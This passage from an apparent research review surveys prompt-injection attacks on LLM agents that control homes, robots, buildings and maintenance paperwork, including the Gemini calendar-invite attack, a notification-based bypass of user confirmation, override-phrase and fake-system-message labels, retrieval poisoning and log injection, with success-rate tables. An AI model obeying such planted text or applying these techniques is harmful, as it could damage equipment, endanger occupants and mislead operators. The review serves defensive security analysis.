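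GPT-4o corrected a mistake in the attacker's text, which suggests that an attacker may not need full knowledge of a control system. The text asked for the value 1, but the point accepted only true or false, so the model wrote "true". The agent also had a tool that listed every point, so an attacker might be able to describe a pump instead of naming it, although all the texts in the post used the exact name.

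Later the same month, *Prompt Injection 101 with n8n* (veganmosfet, 2025) targeted the same mock-up through an agent built on n8n, a platform for automating office tasks with little programming. The test served the attack page from a real domain over an encrypted connection, because a model might trust an address on the local machine more. Tests that serve the attack from a local address could therefore overstate the danger.

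### Calendar invitations that operated a flat

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that August. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes how the attack turned off the lights, raised the shutters over four windows and switched on the boiler in a Tel Aviv flat. The researchers believed that this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences. Unlike the WinCC test, it ran on a commercial service and operated real equipment.

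The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. The invitation's title contained the planted instruction, written in plain English with some imitation system markers. The instruction entered the conversation when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events.

Gemini's design made the next step harder. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each task and calls specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions. One agent cannot start another, and each agent's working text stays private, so a planted title could not make the calendar agent operate the boiler. But the calendar agent included the title in the output it returned to the orchestrator, which can call any agent.

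The planted text therefore instructed Gemini to wait until the user next said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then call the home agent. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar, the orchestrator made the call. Because the call now followed a message from the user, it got around a safeguard against outside text triggering an unrelated agent at once. Wired credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with first demonstrating the technique on Gemini in February 2024.

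The hypothetical chiller agent runs unattended, so no user would be there to thank it and trigger the delayed action. An attacker would probably not need the delay anyway, because the same agent reads the tickets and writes the setpoint, much as Claude read the PDF and wrote the tag in one turn. The technique is more relevant to a building assistant that chats with staff and divides its work among several agents.

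Nassi and colleagues provide videos of their attacks but no trial counts or success rates. They also played the victim, using their own accounts, and supplied the word that triggered the command. A tenant or operator might end the conversation without saying it, although the attack texts for the appliances listed several common replies to make this less likely.

### Fourteen scenarios and their risk ratings

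The appliance attacks are three of 14 scenarios in the paper, which sorts them into five classes:

| What the injected text does | Scenarios and overall risk |
|---|---|
| Steers one conversation | Offensive output (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Plants a false long-term memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Misuses the agent that read it | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
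| Calls a different agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Launches a phone application | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming the user's video (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

Not all 14 were new demonstrations. The disinformation case relies on Rehberger's earlier work, and the worm is a proposed extension of the email theft that could reach the victim's contacts. The paper gives 73 percent as the share of threats at high risk or above, but its list has 10 out of 14, or 71 percent.

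The ratings adapt a risk standard from the car industry. Each threat gets a score for operational, financial, privacy and safety impact, and the highest of the four counts as its impact. For the appliances, the scores were:

| Target | Operational | Financial | Privacy | Safety | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Minor | Negligible | Critical | Severe | Critical |
| Boiler | Minor | Minor | Negligible | Moderate | High |
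| Lights | Minor | Minor | Negligible | Moderate | High |

The "minor" operational rating means only that the user can easily undo the action. Raising a chilled-water setpoint from 7 °C to 12 °C would therefore be minor, because an operator can change it back, even if the warmer water had already caused harm such as an overheated server room. The scale was designed for home users. A building owner would need to score how long the change could go unnoticed and what depends on the equipment.

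The windows are rated critical because of privacy, since someone outside could photograph the user. Their severe safety score assumes that a burglar could climb in. Wired, however, reports that the shutters moved, and raising a shutter exposes a room without opening the window. Google had also limited what Gemini could do in a home, according to launch documentation quoted by Willison (2024) in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*. Google allowed Gemini to control lights, climate and window coverings but blocked some actions on locks, doors and gates, and warned users not to rely on the feature for safety or security.

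The other half of each rating is likelihood, the average of six scores from 0 to 3. By the paper's definitions, a calendar attack gets 3 for needing only standard equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for needing the victim's address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare and 2 for relying on a common user action:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". None of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the planted text. An invitation that worked once in 50 attempts would get the same rating as one that worked every time, so "very likely" here means the attack is easy to try.

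### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to prepare fixes. In a statement in the paper, Google lists more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes. Google also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

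Andy Wen, a security product manager at Google, told Wired that malicious hackers had not used the flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". He also said the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the 14 attacks had worked through email subjects or document titles. But the paper describes only calendar invitations for the attacks on the boiler, windows and lights, so an attacker might have needed the victim to accept the invitation, use a permissive setting or already know the sender.

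### A second route through phone notifications

The fixes blocked the original method but not a new one. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports later work by Or Yair, one of the three researchers, on Gemini's voice assistant for Android phones.

Yair first found another place to plant text, in the notifications that the assistant can read out. Anyone able to send the victim a message through WhatsApp, Slack or SMS could therefore add text to the assistant's input. This could change what the assistant said, for instance by making it report a false message from the user's manager, but it was not enough to operate an appliance. When Yair put the old delayed trigger in a notification, Gemini refused every time, though the post does not give the number of attempts.

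Yair inferred by trial and error that Google had added a check comparing the user's reply with Gemini's previous output. If Gemini had asked whether to open the window and the user said yes, the command went through. The new attack made Gemini ask that question in a form the user would not understand or notice, together with a harmless question the user would answer. The system treated the "yes" as permission, and the attack again reached the windows, boiler and lights.

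Both this attack and the WinCC demonstration got past human approval. The WinCC engineer had approved all future writes in advance, while Gemini's user approved something without knowing what it was. If a BMS assistant asks "Shall I apply the change?" at the end of a long summary, its user could also approve a change unknowingly, provided the injected text also influences how the summary describes it. Nobody appears to have tested this on a building assistant.

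Yair also got Gemini to save a false fact to its long-term memory and to schedule a recurring task. The earlier method had failed at both. The task read the user's recent messages every evening and did not control an appliance. In a building, a recurring task could be more useful to an attacker than a single write, because it could raise the setpoint again after each morning's reset.

SafeBreach reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025, the same month that the calendar attack became public. Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its classifier had stopped the reported attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fix runs on Google's servers, so users did not need to install anything, and that there is no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack.

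The speed of the bypass counts against an estimate in the first paper. Nassi and colleagues had calculated that five defences combined would reduce the risk from the windows to medium and from the boiler and lights to low. They reasoned that an attacker would then need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised processors, details of the defences and several months of work. Google's fixes were not exactly that combination, but Yair got around them by experimenting on a phone. Yair had the advantage of seeing every reply, which an attacker targeting somebody else's assistant cannot do.

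### Building software without a public demonstration

No comparable public demonstration appears to exist for BACnet equipment, the widely used home automation platform Home Assistant, or a commercial building assistant. The software that such an attack would use is already available. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* page documents an official connection that lets applications such as Claude and ChatGPT control the platform. The owner chooses which sets of tools the application may use, and one set comes from the integration for KNX, a control standard found in offices as well as homes.

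The BACnet server on PyPI is advertised as providing a secure connection between LLM agents and building devices. That security can keep outsiders off the connection, but an injected command comes from the agent, which is already connected.

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *HA Integration Dev* (2026), an audit of one Home Assistant template, found that the template copies the state of every device into the agent's system prompt, which also holds the operator's standing instructions. Headings separate the devices from the rules, but no unique markers show where untrusted data begins and ends. If a device reports free text as its state, that text would appear beside the operator's rules in the prompt of an agent that can call any Home Assistant service. The audit flagged this as a surface for indirect prompt injection but still rated the template "safe" overall.

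## Experiments with text from sensors and surroundings

Researchers have measured how often attacks on LLM-directed robots succeed in simulation. The demonstrations on the WinCC mock-up and the Gemini home did not measure this. In the robot experiments, the attacker's text or forged data reaches the model as a label, speech, a range-sensor reading or a notice in the room. No published controlled experiment appears to have injected text into an LLM that controls heating, cooling or energy use. The closest case is the boiler that Nassi and colleagues switched on through a calendar invitation.

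### The nearest tests on energy systems

Suitable controllers for such an experiment already exist. Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ThermoLLM*, describe an LLM that chooses heating and cooling setpoints for a simulated five-zone office. *Office in the Loop* reports a trial in a real office, where an AI agent predicted setpoints and cut energy use by up to 48 percent. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) does consider prompt injection, and its software checks each request in three layers before the model sees it. But its evaluation used only valid requests, and the paper leaves adversarial testing by security experts to future work.

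*Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) describes an attack on five LLMs that were asked whether short messages reported an incident at a renewable energy facility. The 423 messages came from public news. Without an attack, the models were right 89 to 94 percent of the time. When the researchers appended a short text claiming that the message was a special case and the answer had to be "no", all five models missed every genuine incident. When the text gave "yes" as the required answer, four of the five flagged nearly every harmless message.

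The attacker in this test knew the system's general purpose but never saw its answers, like the tenant with the help-desk account. The models tested are now old, and they did not control anything. The result is most relevant to an LLM that sorts alarms or tenants' complaints, where a planted "no" could hide a real fault.

Raval and colleagues tested three LLMs that explain the decisions of a simulated electricity controller. Text planted in the field that names each reading's source got all three to leak data, while other types of attack had mixed results. The paper gives no trial counts for these attacks. In a separate test without injected text, the controller chose to change generation in the wrong direction, and the prompt implied that the choice was correct. Each LLM justified the choice in 80 to 95 percent of its 20 cases. An operator who asks a similar assistant why the chilled water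 is at 12 °C might therefore get a convincing reason for an injected setpoint.

### A robot that follows labels

In *RIPA*, published in June 2026, Dorzhiev tested a simulated wheeled robot that reads a label on an object and drives to the zone named there. An LLM turns the label into one of a few permitted actions, and ordinary software converts the action into a speed command. The normal label sends the robot to zone A. Three attack labels each mention zone A and then try to redirect the robot to zone B. One tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, another imitates a system message on a new line, and the third puts the new order between tags like those that mark instructions in some models' prompts.

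An attack succeeded if the robot moved towards zone B. Dorzhiev ran each label 100 times on each of five models, supplying it as text without the camera step:

| Model | Parameters | Direct override | Fake system message | Instruction tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
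| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Every attack succeeded against the smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter model, while the direct override failed every time against two models of intermediate size. Dorzhiev suggests that training had made these two models resist phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" but not other ways of giving the same order. The test can't isolate the effect of size because it included only one model of each size, and the models also differed in maker and training.

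Twelve of the 15 results are exactly 0 or 100 percent. Dorzhiev set the models to pick the most probable next token each time, so repeated runs mostly repeated the same calculation. The 1,500 runs are strong evidence about these three labels but much weaker evidence about how often a new wording would work.

Repetition did matter for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose hosted service gave varying answers. The instruction tags appeared to work every time in five runs, but the success rate over 100 runs was 61 percent. A true rate of 61 percent would produce five successes in a row about 8 percent of the time. Dorzhiev counted an attack as failed if the service took more than eight seconds to reply, which accounted for 15 of the 39 failures. A building agent that can wait minutes would usually get its answer. Without these timeouts, the rate would be 61 out of 85, or 72 percent.

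The robot also took its normal orders from the labels, which makes them a direct channel under the rule in *When Prompts Control Robots*. An attacker who could replace a label could simply have written "zone B" on it. The rates are therefore more relevant to an agent that carries out work orders than to the chiller agent, which reads work orders only for background.

### The same labels as images and speech

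To test the camera channel, Dorzhiev generated five images of label text, one of them blurred. Text recognition software read the attack wording correctly, but a filter blocked all four attack labels before they reached the model. The experiment therefore did not measure an attack success rate for the whole path from image to movement. The images were clean graphics, which are easier to read than a dirty label photographed at an angle in a plant room.

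To measure success rates for the speech channel, Dorzhiev turned the labels into synthetic speech, transcribed each recording once with the speech recognition program Whisper, and gave each transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. The direct override and the fake system message each worked in all 30 runs. The instruction tags worked in 29 runs, and the other timed out.

Whisper had badly garbled the tagged version, turning the tags into ordinary words. Yet the garbled text succeeded more often than the original, which had worked in 61 of 100 runs on the same model. The tags may have made the typed order look more suspicious, or the changed wording may have happened to suit the model. Either way, speech recognition errors can't be relied on to stop an attack. The test did not include background noise or different voices.

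### Forged distances

Dorzhiev's third channel is forged distance readings, which contain no instruction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash responded as the attacker wanted in all 30 runs for each of three forgeries. A false obstacle in front made the robot turn left, and false obstacles on all sides made it stop. It also stopped when the forged readings showed a clear path ahead but obstacles in the other seven directions.

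The first two responses would have been correct if the readings had been true. An ordinary obstacle-avoidance program would probably have done the same, so these results show that the controller relied on its sensor, not that the model followed an attacker's instructions. Dorzhiev acknowledges that the 100 percent success rate was to be expected, because nothing checked the readings against another sensor or earlier readings. The third response is more specific to the model, which stopped although it could have driven forward. Because all three attacks are closer to false data injection, their success rate should not be averaged with the rates for planted text.

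In buildings, an attacker can forge a reading without access to the network. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) gives the example of covering a temperature sensor with insulation. *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) simulated two attacks on the temperature reading of a large room in Florida. One added 1 °C to the reading for 12 hours, and the other replaced it with a constant just above the setpoint. Both raised the cooling system's energy use above the 1,304 kWh it needed without an attack.

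### Television speech and overheard conversation

Much of the speech and text in a room is not meant as a command. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) acted out and recorded scenes in a home with smart lights, cameras and a television. For each of 17 clips, a model had to decide whether to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user. In 14 clips, the correct choice was to block the action or ask. Three of these involved television speech or on-screen text, and most of the others involved people talking to each other or harmless movements that resembled an emergency.

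The six set-ups that used a single model carried out between zero and four of the 14 unwanted actions. The one that carried out four received a transcript of the sound as well as the video. But none of the six carried out any of the three actions that were needed, including an alert for a person who had fallen. A program that always refused would have been right in 82 percent of the clips.

Attack success rates can be low because a model does almost nothing, like a chiller agent that ignored every ticket. The clips contained no deliberate attacker, and there were too few of them to establish a rate for any one type of scene.

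### Attack styles in a simulated kitchen

*When Prompts Control Robots*, published in August 2026, compares direct and indirect injection on the same system. GPT-4o-mini controlled household robots in a simulated kitchen through a planning program called LLaMAR. In the main task, a robot had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. In most tests, the attacker wanted it to break a mug and an egg instead. The attacker knew the surroundings and the robots' names but not the prompts.

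The researchers added the attack text either to the task description or to the list of things the robot had observed, as if it had read a notice on the counter. They ran each combination five times. Their ASR is the share of the attacker's listed actions that the robot completed, so breaking only the mug counts as 50 percent:

| Attack style | ASR through observations | ASR through the task |
|---|---|---|
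| Plain instruction | 20% | 50% |
| Fake system override | 50% | 50% |
| False contamination notice | 70% | 60% |
| False fault report that redirects the task | 20% | 0% |
| Imitation of the robot's command format | 70% | 60% |

Each of the five runs had two objects to break, so a difference of 10 percentage points is one object. The plain instruction was noticeably less successful as an observation than as part of the task, so the model seems to have distinguished somewhat between the two. The contamination notice and the imitation commands each worked about equally well through both channels.

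The false fault report claimed that the fridge was leaking and that the food should go in the bin. The robot rarely threw the food away, but it put nothing away in any of the ten runs. The low ASR therefore understates the harm, because it doesn't count the work the attack stopped. A ticket reporting a broken pump could have a similar effect if it made the chiller agent stop adjusting the plant altogether.

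A longer goal was harder to reach through observations. The robot had to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. For the three styles tested with both goals, the average ASR through observations fell from 63 percent for breaking objects to 15 percent for the knife. Through the task description, it fell only from 57 to 45 percent. The researchers attribute this to the part of LLaMAR that plans ahead, which received the altered task but not the altered observations. Changing a chilled-water setpoint takes one write, so in this respect it is closer to breaking an object than to the knife task.

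In 10 of the 80 single-robot runs (12.5 percent), the robot completed both its own task and the attacker's, so checking only that the food was in the fridge would have missed the attack. Only the attacker's task succeeded in 44 runs, only the legitimate task in 6, and neither in 20. The study must have counted partial success for the attacker. It reports 35 attacker successes in the 50 runs of the first goal, which would require 70 completed actions if each success included both listed actions, but the reported rates amount to only about 45 of 100. The robot was also unreliable without an attack, finishing the fridge task in 7 of 10 runs.

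LLaMAR has no text recognition, so the researchers inserted the notices directly into its list of observations. They call their rates an upper bound because a real camera would misread some notices, but this bound applies only to the texts and the model they tested. The rates also varied with the task. The fake system override had an attack success rate of 50 percent in the fridge task and 90 percent in the food-slicing task, because slicing led the robot past the egg.

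### How an instruction spread between robots

When several robots worked together, a single LLM call contained all their observations and returned an action for each robot. The researchers put the contamination notice in the first robot's observations and left the second robot's clean. In each of the five runs, the second robot carried out at least one of the attacker's actions. When the notice was in the second robot's observations, the first robot never carried out any of them. In teams of three, a notice given to the first robot affected each of the others in three of five runs, and a notice given to the last robot affected neither of the others.

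The researchers attribute this to the order of the text, arguing that the model had already chosen the first robot's action before it read the second robot's notice. This does not fit their description of the system, in which the model receives all the observations before it writes any action. The model may instead have tended to assign extra jobs to later robots. When both robots received the notice as an observation, the second carried out an average of 7.2 hostile actions per run and the first 2.4.

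Teams completed both the legitimate task and the attacker's goal in 13 of 30 runs (43 percent). Often the robot that had received the notice continued its normal work while another robot broke the objects. An investigator who looked only at that second robot's inputs would have found no attack text.

Giving each robot its own LLM call reduced the spread. In a repeat of the two-robot test, the clean robot misbehaved in three of five runs with the shared call and in none with separate calls. The robot with the notice still followed it. The team then wrote a notice that presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food, and this reached the second robot through the robots' shared memory. In four of five runs, the second robot began citing contamination as the reason for its normal work. In one run, it broke the egg after finishing its own task.

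Bhatt and colleagues' building controller has the same structure, since it chooses setpoints for all five zones in one response. If such a controller also read tickets, a ticket about one zone might change the temperature in another.

### From robots to buildings

Building controls act more slowly than robots. The LLM controller in *ThermoLLM* acts every 15 minutes, and rooms take time to warm up. *Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022) gives an idea of the time scale, although it involved no LLM and its attacker used stolen server credentials. The attacker raised the supply air setpoint to 95 °F (35 °C) for one hour on a simulated August morning in Chicago. The room temperature rose to 80 °F (27 °C) and took about three hours to return to normal.

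An LLM controller with 15-minute steps would have had about four chances to correct the setpoint during that hour, but it might not have used them. *ThermoLLM* puts the last ten steps in each prompt, so an injected setpoint would remain in the model's input for two and a half hours. The model might notice that the rooms were getting warmer, or it might treat the new setpoint as normal. An operator would have more time to step in than with a robot driving the wrong way, but could more easily miss a slow rise in temperature.

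Buildings have many more places to plant text. A large one can have tens of thousands of BMS points, according to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026), but an LLM reads only some of them. *ThermoLLM* retrieves the labels and connections relevant to each zone, and the rest of its live data is mostly numbers. The labels come from the building's configuration file, which a tenant cannot normally edit. An agent that reads alarms, logs or tickets is much more exposed to planted text.

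A test on server logs is closer to the situation of a building-control agent than the robot tests are. *LogJack* (2026) hid instructions in the logs that LLM agents read when diagnosing faults in cloud systems. It tested 42 attack texts on eight models from seven providers, and counted cases where a model ran the planted command word for word separately from cases where the text only influenced its actions. A test on BMS alarms would need the same distinction, because an alarm text could lead an agent to raise a setpoint without giving it an exact command.

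Cameras matter less in buildings, because an LLM can control a heating system from temperatures, occupancy and weather data. A notice taped to a chiller can't affect an agent that receives no camera images. Bhatt and colleagues report that thermal images did not significantly improve the balance of energy use and comfort in an earlier office trial. Speech could still matter where a meeting room's voice assistant can change the temperature.

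Some obstacles to attacking robots are missing in buildings. The kitchen robot had to find the egg before it could break it, while a building agent usually has a list of points. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks borrowed from chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions that do not exist. A building agent with a write tool needs only a valid point and a number. Tests on robots could therefore underestimate the risk to buildings.

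Local controllers and fixed limits would reduce the damage from a successful injection, although the model might follow the planted text just as often. The kitchen simulator carried out almost every hostile action that the model attempted, whereas *ThermoLLM* checks each setpoint before applying it and allows cooling setpoints only between 23.25 and 30 °C. An attacker could still ask for 30 °C in every zone, which could make the office very uncomfortable on a hot day.

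## Experiments with maintenance records and technical documents

Neubauer and colleagues note that building maintenance technicians rely on equipment manuals, inspection records and institutional knowledge, and that LLM systems can bring these sources together. In November 2026, three researchers at Purdue University published *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, which measures what happens when someone plants instructions in such documents. The models in the test wrote industrial paperwork and did not control any equipment.

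### Six kinds of industrial paperwork

In each trial, a model read a source document and turned it into a structured record. In the predictive maintenance task, the model wrote work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. In the other five tasks, it converted a datasheet into a standard product description, summarised the hazards in a chemical safety sheet, extracted a vendor's answers to a request for a quote, wrote a quality-control report from an inspector's notes, or classified goods for customs.

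Some of these documents are not publicly available, so the researchers had five LLMs write one document each per task from a template and then corrected the results by hand. The same five models took the test: GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and three small open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. (The paper calls the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in its description of the set-up and Sonnet 5 in its results.)

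The researchers delivered the attack text in two ways. In passive trials they hid it at a random place in the source document, as a tenant might hide a remark in a ticket. In active trials they added it to the end of the prompt, which in a building would require access to the software that assembles the prompt. The attack texts had five kinds of goal:

| Category | Building example | ASR by task |
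|---|---|---|
| Falsify a fact | A chiller's service interval becomes 12 months instead of 3 | 74% (procurement) to 97% (predictive maintenance) |
| Override the task | The model writes a work order for a different pump | 36% (customs) to 58% (predictive maintenance) |
| Suppress information | The work order leaves out a refrigerant leak | 27% (predictive maintenance) to 78% (quality control) |
| Break the schema | The urgency appears in a field that the maintenance software doesn't read | 61% to 71% |
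| Exfiltrate data | A plant-room door code appears in a work order for an outside contractor | 61% to 71% |

A program scored each trial by searching the output for a sign of success, such as a fixed phrase that the attack was meant to insert. Of the 3,000 attack trials, 1,953 (65.1 percent) succeeded. Average success rates by task ranged from 59.0 percent for customs to 70.4 percent for product descriptions and quality control. Passive attacks succeeded in 57.0 percent of trials and active ones in 73.2 percent, perhaps because text at the end of the prompt is closest to where the model starts writing.

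Attack success depended much more on the model than on the task. Attacks succeeded 83.8 to 89.7 percent of the time against the three small models, 55.8 percent against GPT-4o and 10.7 percent against Claude. Without the small models, the overall rate would have been about 33 percent, so the headline figure is a poor guide to the risk in a building that uses a different model.

Claude's output sometimes included a warning about the attack. For one procurement document, the output had such a warning and used the real quote of $11,040 instead of a planted price of one cent. For another, the warning repeated a confidential reference number and so leaked it.

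### Work orders written from sensor logs

Predictive maintenance is the task closest to building operation, because the model reads the same kinds of text and numbers as the hypothetical chiller agent. The attack success rate averaged 64.0 percent but varied widely by category. Falsification succeeded in 97 percent of trials and override in 58 percent, both the highest rates for any task. Suppression succeeded in only 27 percent, the lowest. These figures imply an average of about 69 percent for the other two categories.

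Even Claude, the most resistant model, seems to have accepted most of the false maintenance facts. Across all six tasks, falsification worked on Claude in 45 percent of trials. But on the maintenance task, falsification failed in only three of 100 trials across all five models. The study's totals suggest that each model had 20 of those trials. If so, Claude accepted the false fact in at least 17 of its 20.

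Those 100 trials reused five documents and very few attack texts. The paper reports three variants of each attack, but the total of 3,000 trials is consistent with only two. Because of this reuse, the 97 percent rate is weaker evidence about new texts, as with the repeated labels in Dorzhiev's robot test.

The researchers suggest that the rate for suppression may be low because missing information is more noticeable in some tasks than in others. Another possibility is that a work order exists to describe a fault, so a model that left it out would have little to write, and the sensor log may still show the fault even when a planted note tells the model to omit it. The study tested neither explanation.

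The researchers also made 150 runs without an attack but do not report how often those runs met the success criteria. This hardly matters when the criterion is a fixed phrase that no model would write by chance, but it matters more for suppression, because a model may sometimes leave out a fault without being attacked.

### Why a false fact can succeed where an order fails

The Purdue researchers think falsification works because it resembles ordinary use. People often tell a model that a figure is wrong and needs correcting, whereas an override openly contradicts the model's original instructions. Their results fit this explanation but do not rule out others. Some override texts also told the model to insert a phrase announcing that the injection had succeeded, so the models may have been reacting to the odd wording rather than to the override itself.

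In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested LLM agents that diagnose faults in web applications by reading logs and other operating records. The attacker had no account on the system and sent it faulty requests, which produced error messages containing the attacker's text. That text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended a harmful fix, such as downgrading a program to a version with a known security flaw.

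The team tried 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and harmful fix, five times each. In about 90 percent of the 180 trials, the agent's proposed solution matched the attacker's. The rate was 96 percent with GPT-4o and 84 percent with GPT-4.1.

The researchers then kept the harmful fix but replaced the false cause with ten standard injection phrases. They used the application, agent and model that had been easiest to fool and ran each phrase three times. None of these attacks succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs. With about 30 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 12 percent, far below 90 percent.

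The successful texts also recommended an action, so the comparison was not purely between facts and orders. The reason given for the action changed. A false cause in the log made the harmful fix look like the solution to the problem the agent was already working on. Nobody has measured whether the tenant's remark about the repair would work as often on a building management system.

The disguise can matter even when the attacker's goal stays the same. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in synthetic security logs to make GPT-4o mini treat attacks on a computer network as harmless. The model had to label each log entry, summarise it or recommend a response. With no defences in place, the success rates over 120 malicious entries per combination were:

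| Disguise | Label | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the log's own structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Imitation of encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

False claims of authority, which are a type of false fact, worked best for labels. The imitation structure worked best for summaries, where the model usually left out the attack or played it down and rarely called the entry harmless outright. An LLM that summarises building alarms for the night shift could therefore hide a fault without stating anything false. However, GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a building's alarm texts are usually harder for an outsider to write than the fields of a web request.

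### How a planted record reaches the model

In the trials on industrial paperwork, the researchers gave the model the altered document directly. In a building with years of records, a search step usually decides what the model reads. A planted record has to get into the store, the search has to fetch it, and the model has to believe it:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(fetched, if stored) × P(believed, if fetched)

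Whether an attacker can store an injected prompt depends on who can write to the system and how much text a field accepts. Documented length limits may be unreliable. In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a security consultant found that Windows recorded a 120-character username from a failed login, although online documentation gave a limit of 20. The consultant used the username and domain fields to make an LLM report the wrong computer as the source of the login. This was a single demonstration with an unnamed model, but it suggests that building owners should test the length limits on point descriptions and ticket fields themselves.

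*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an agent that analyses real work orders for 11 chillers and recommends new ones. Its retrieval function returns the work orders for a chosen chiller and period, so it would return a planted record with the right equipment number and date without ranking it against other text. Zhou and Patel did not test attacks.

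Their system also uses an LLM to assign each free-text work order one of 137 failure or maintenance codes. If later steps used only the code, an instruction hidden in the description would not reach them, but false information could still affect which code was assigned. A work order that falsely reports a compressor overhaul could receive the code for one, and the forecasts of future maintenance would then include an overhaul that never happened.

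Other systems search by meaning. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves records from a vector store, where each record has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The search turns the question into an embedding q and typically compares it with each record's embedding d by cosine similarity:

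sim(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The model receives only the few records with the highest retrieval scores. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that this can stop an attack before the model reads it. When they planted one text in each of 11 public document collections and asked ordinary questions, a general instruction to answer "yes" never reached the top five results.

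The attack became practical once a program had chosen about ten extra tokens to raise the planted text's similarity score. On most collections, the search fetched that text almost every time. The program needed the target question and access to the embedding model, but not the model's weights. Running it cost as little as 21 cents per question. An attacker who guesses the wrong embedding model may do much worse. Tokens chosen with one small open model worked only 10 percent of the time on an OpenAI model. The study did not test systems that combine this search with keyword search or re-rank the results.

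An attacker may need to do less to get a false fact retrieved, because it already resembles the question. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) added one false passage to a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages for each of 921 general-knowledge questions. The search returned ten passages per question, and for about 61.5 percent of questions these included an ordinary false passage, written without any attempt to influence the search. Chang and colleagues used different collections and returned only five results, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a note about a chiller's service interval will score well when someone asks about that interval.

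Korn also measured how often GPT-5 mini gave the false answer. One system searched once and answered, while an agent could search again and look for confirmation. The optimised passage contained the question itself and claimed that many sources with the correct answer were out of date:

| System and false passage | Fetched | False answer, if fetched | False answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, ordinary passage | about 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.8% |
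| Agent, ordinary passage | about 61.5% | 17.1% | 11.4% |
| Single search, optimised passage | about 100% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Agent, optimised passage | about 100% | 45.9% | 45.9% |

The formula gives 0.615 × 0.521, or 32.0 percent, for the first row. The remaining 0.8 points come from questions on which the system gave the false answer without fetching the passage. Among questions that each system answered correctly without an attack, the rates after fetching an ordinary passage are slightly lower, at 49.3 percent for the single search and 14.9 percent for the agent.

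The agent's advantage may be smaller in a building. Korn chose questions for which the search also found a passage with the correct answer, and many of the answers may have been in GPT-5 mini's training data. The date of a particular chiller's last compressor overhaul would not be in that data, and one work order may be the only record of it. The claim that older sources are out of date would also look natural in maintenance files, where a new service bulletin often replaces an old one.

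Attacks through logs also depend on chance, because an agent reads only part of them. In the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, the attack worked less often on an online shop than on a social network, mainly because the shop produced more records that the attacker couldn't influence. Thousands of routine alarms in a large BMS might protect an agent in the same way, unless the attacker can time the planted text to coincide with the fault the agent is investigating.

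### From a false record to a command

None of these studies asked a technician to review the output. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* counts a work order containing a phrase that announces a successful injection as a success, although it would look wrong to anyone. It gives equal weight to a work order with a service interval of 12 months instead of 3, which a technician who doesn't know the machine could easily accept. The published rates therefore don't measure how many false work orders would pass human review.

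An agent may also make a false record more convincing. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that their agents often supported the attacker's explanation with real details the attacker had not provided, such as the exact version of the server software. The researchers expect this to help a harmful fix get past human reviewers, but they did not test it.

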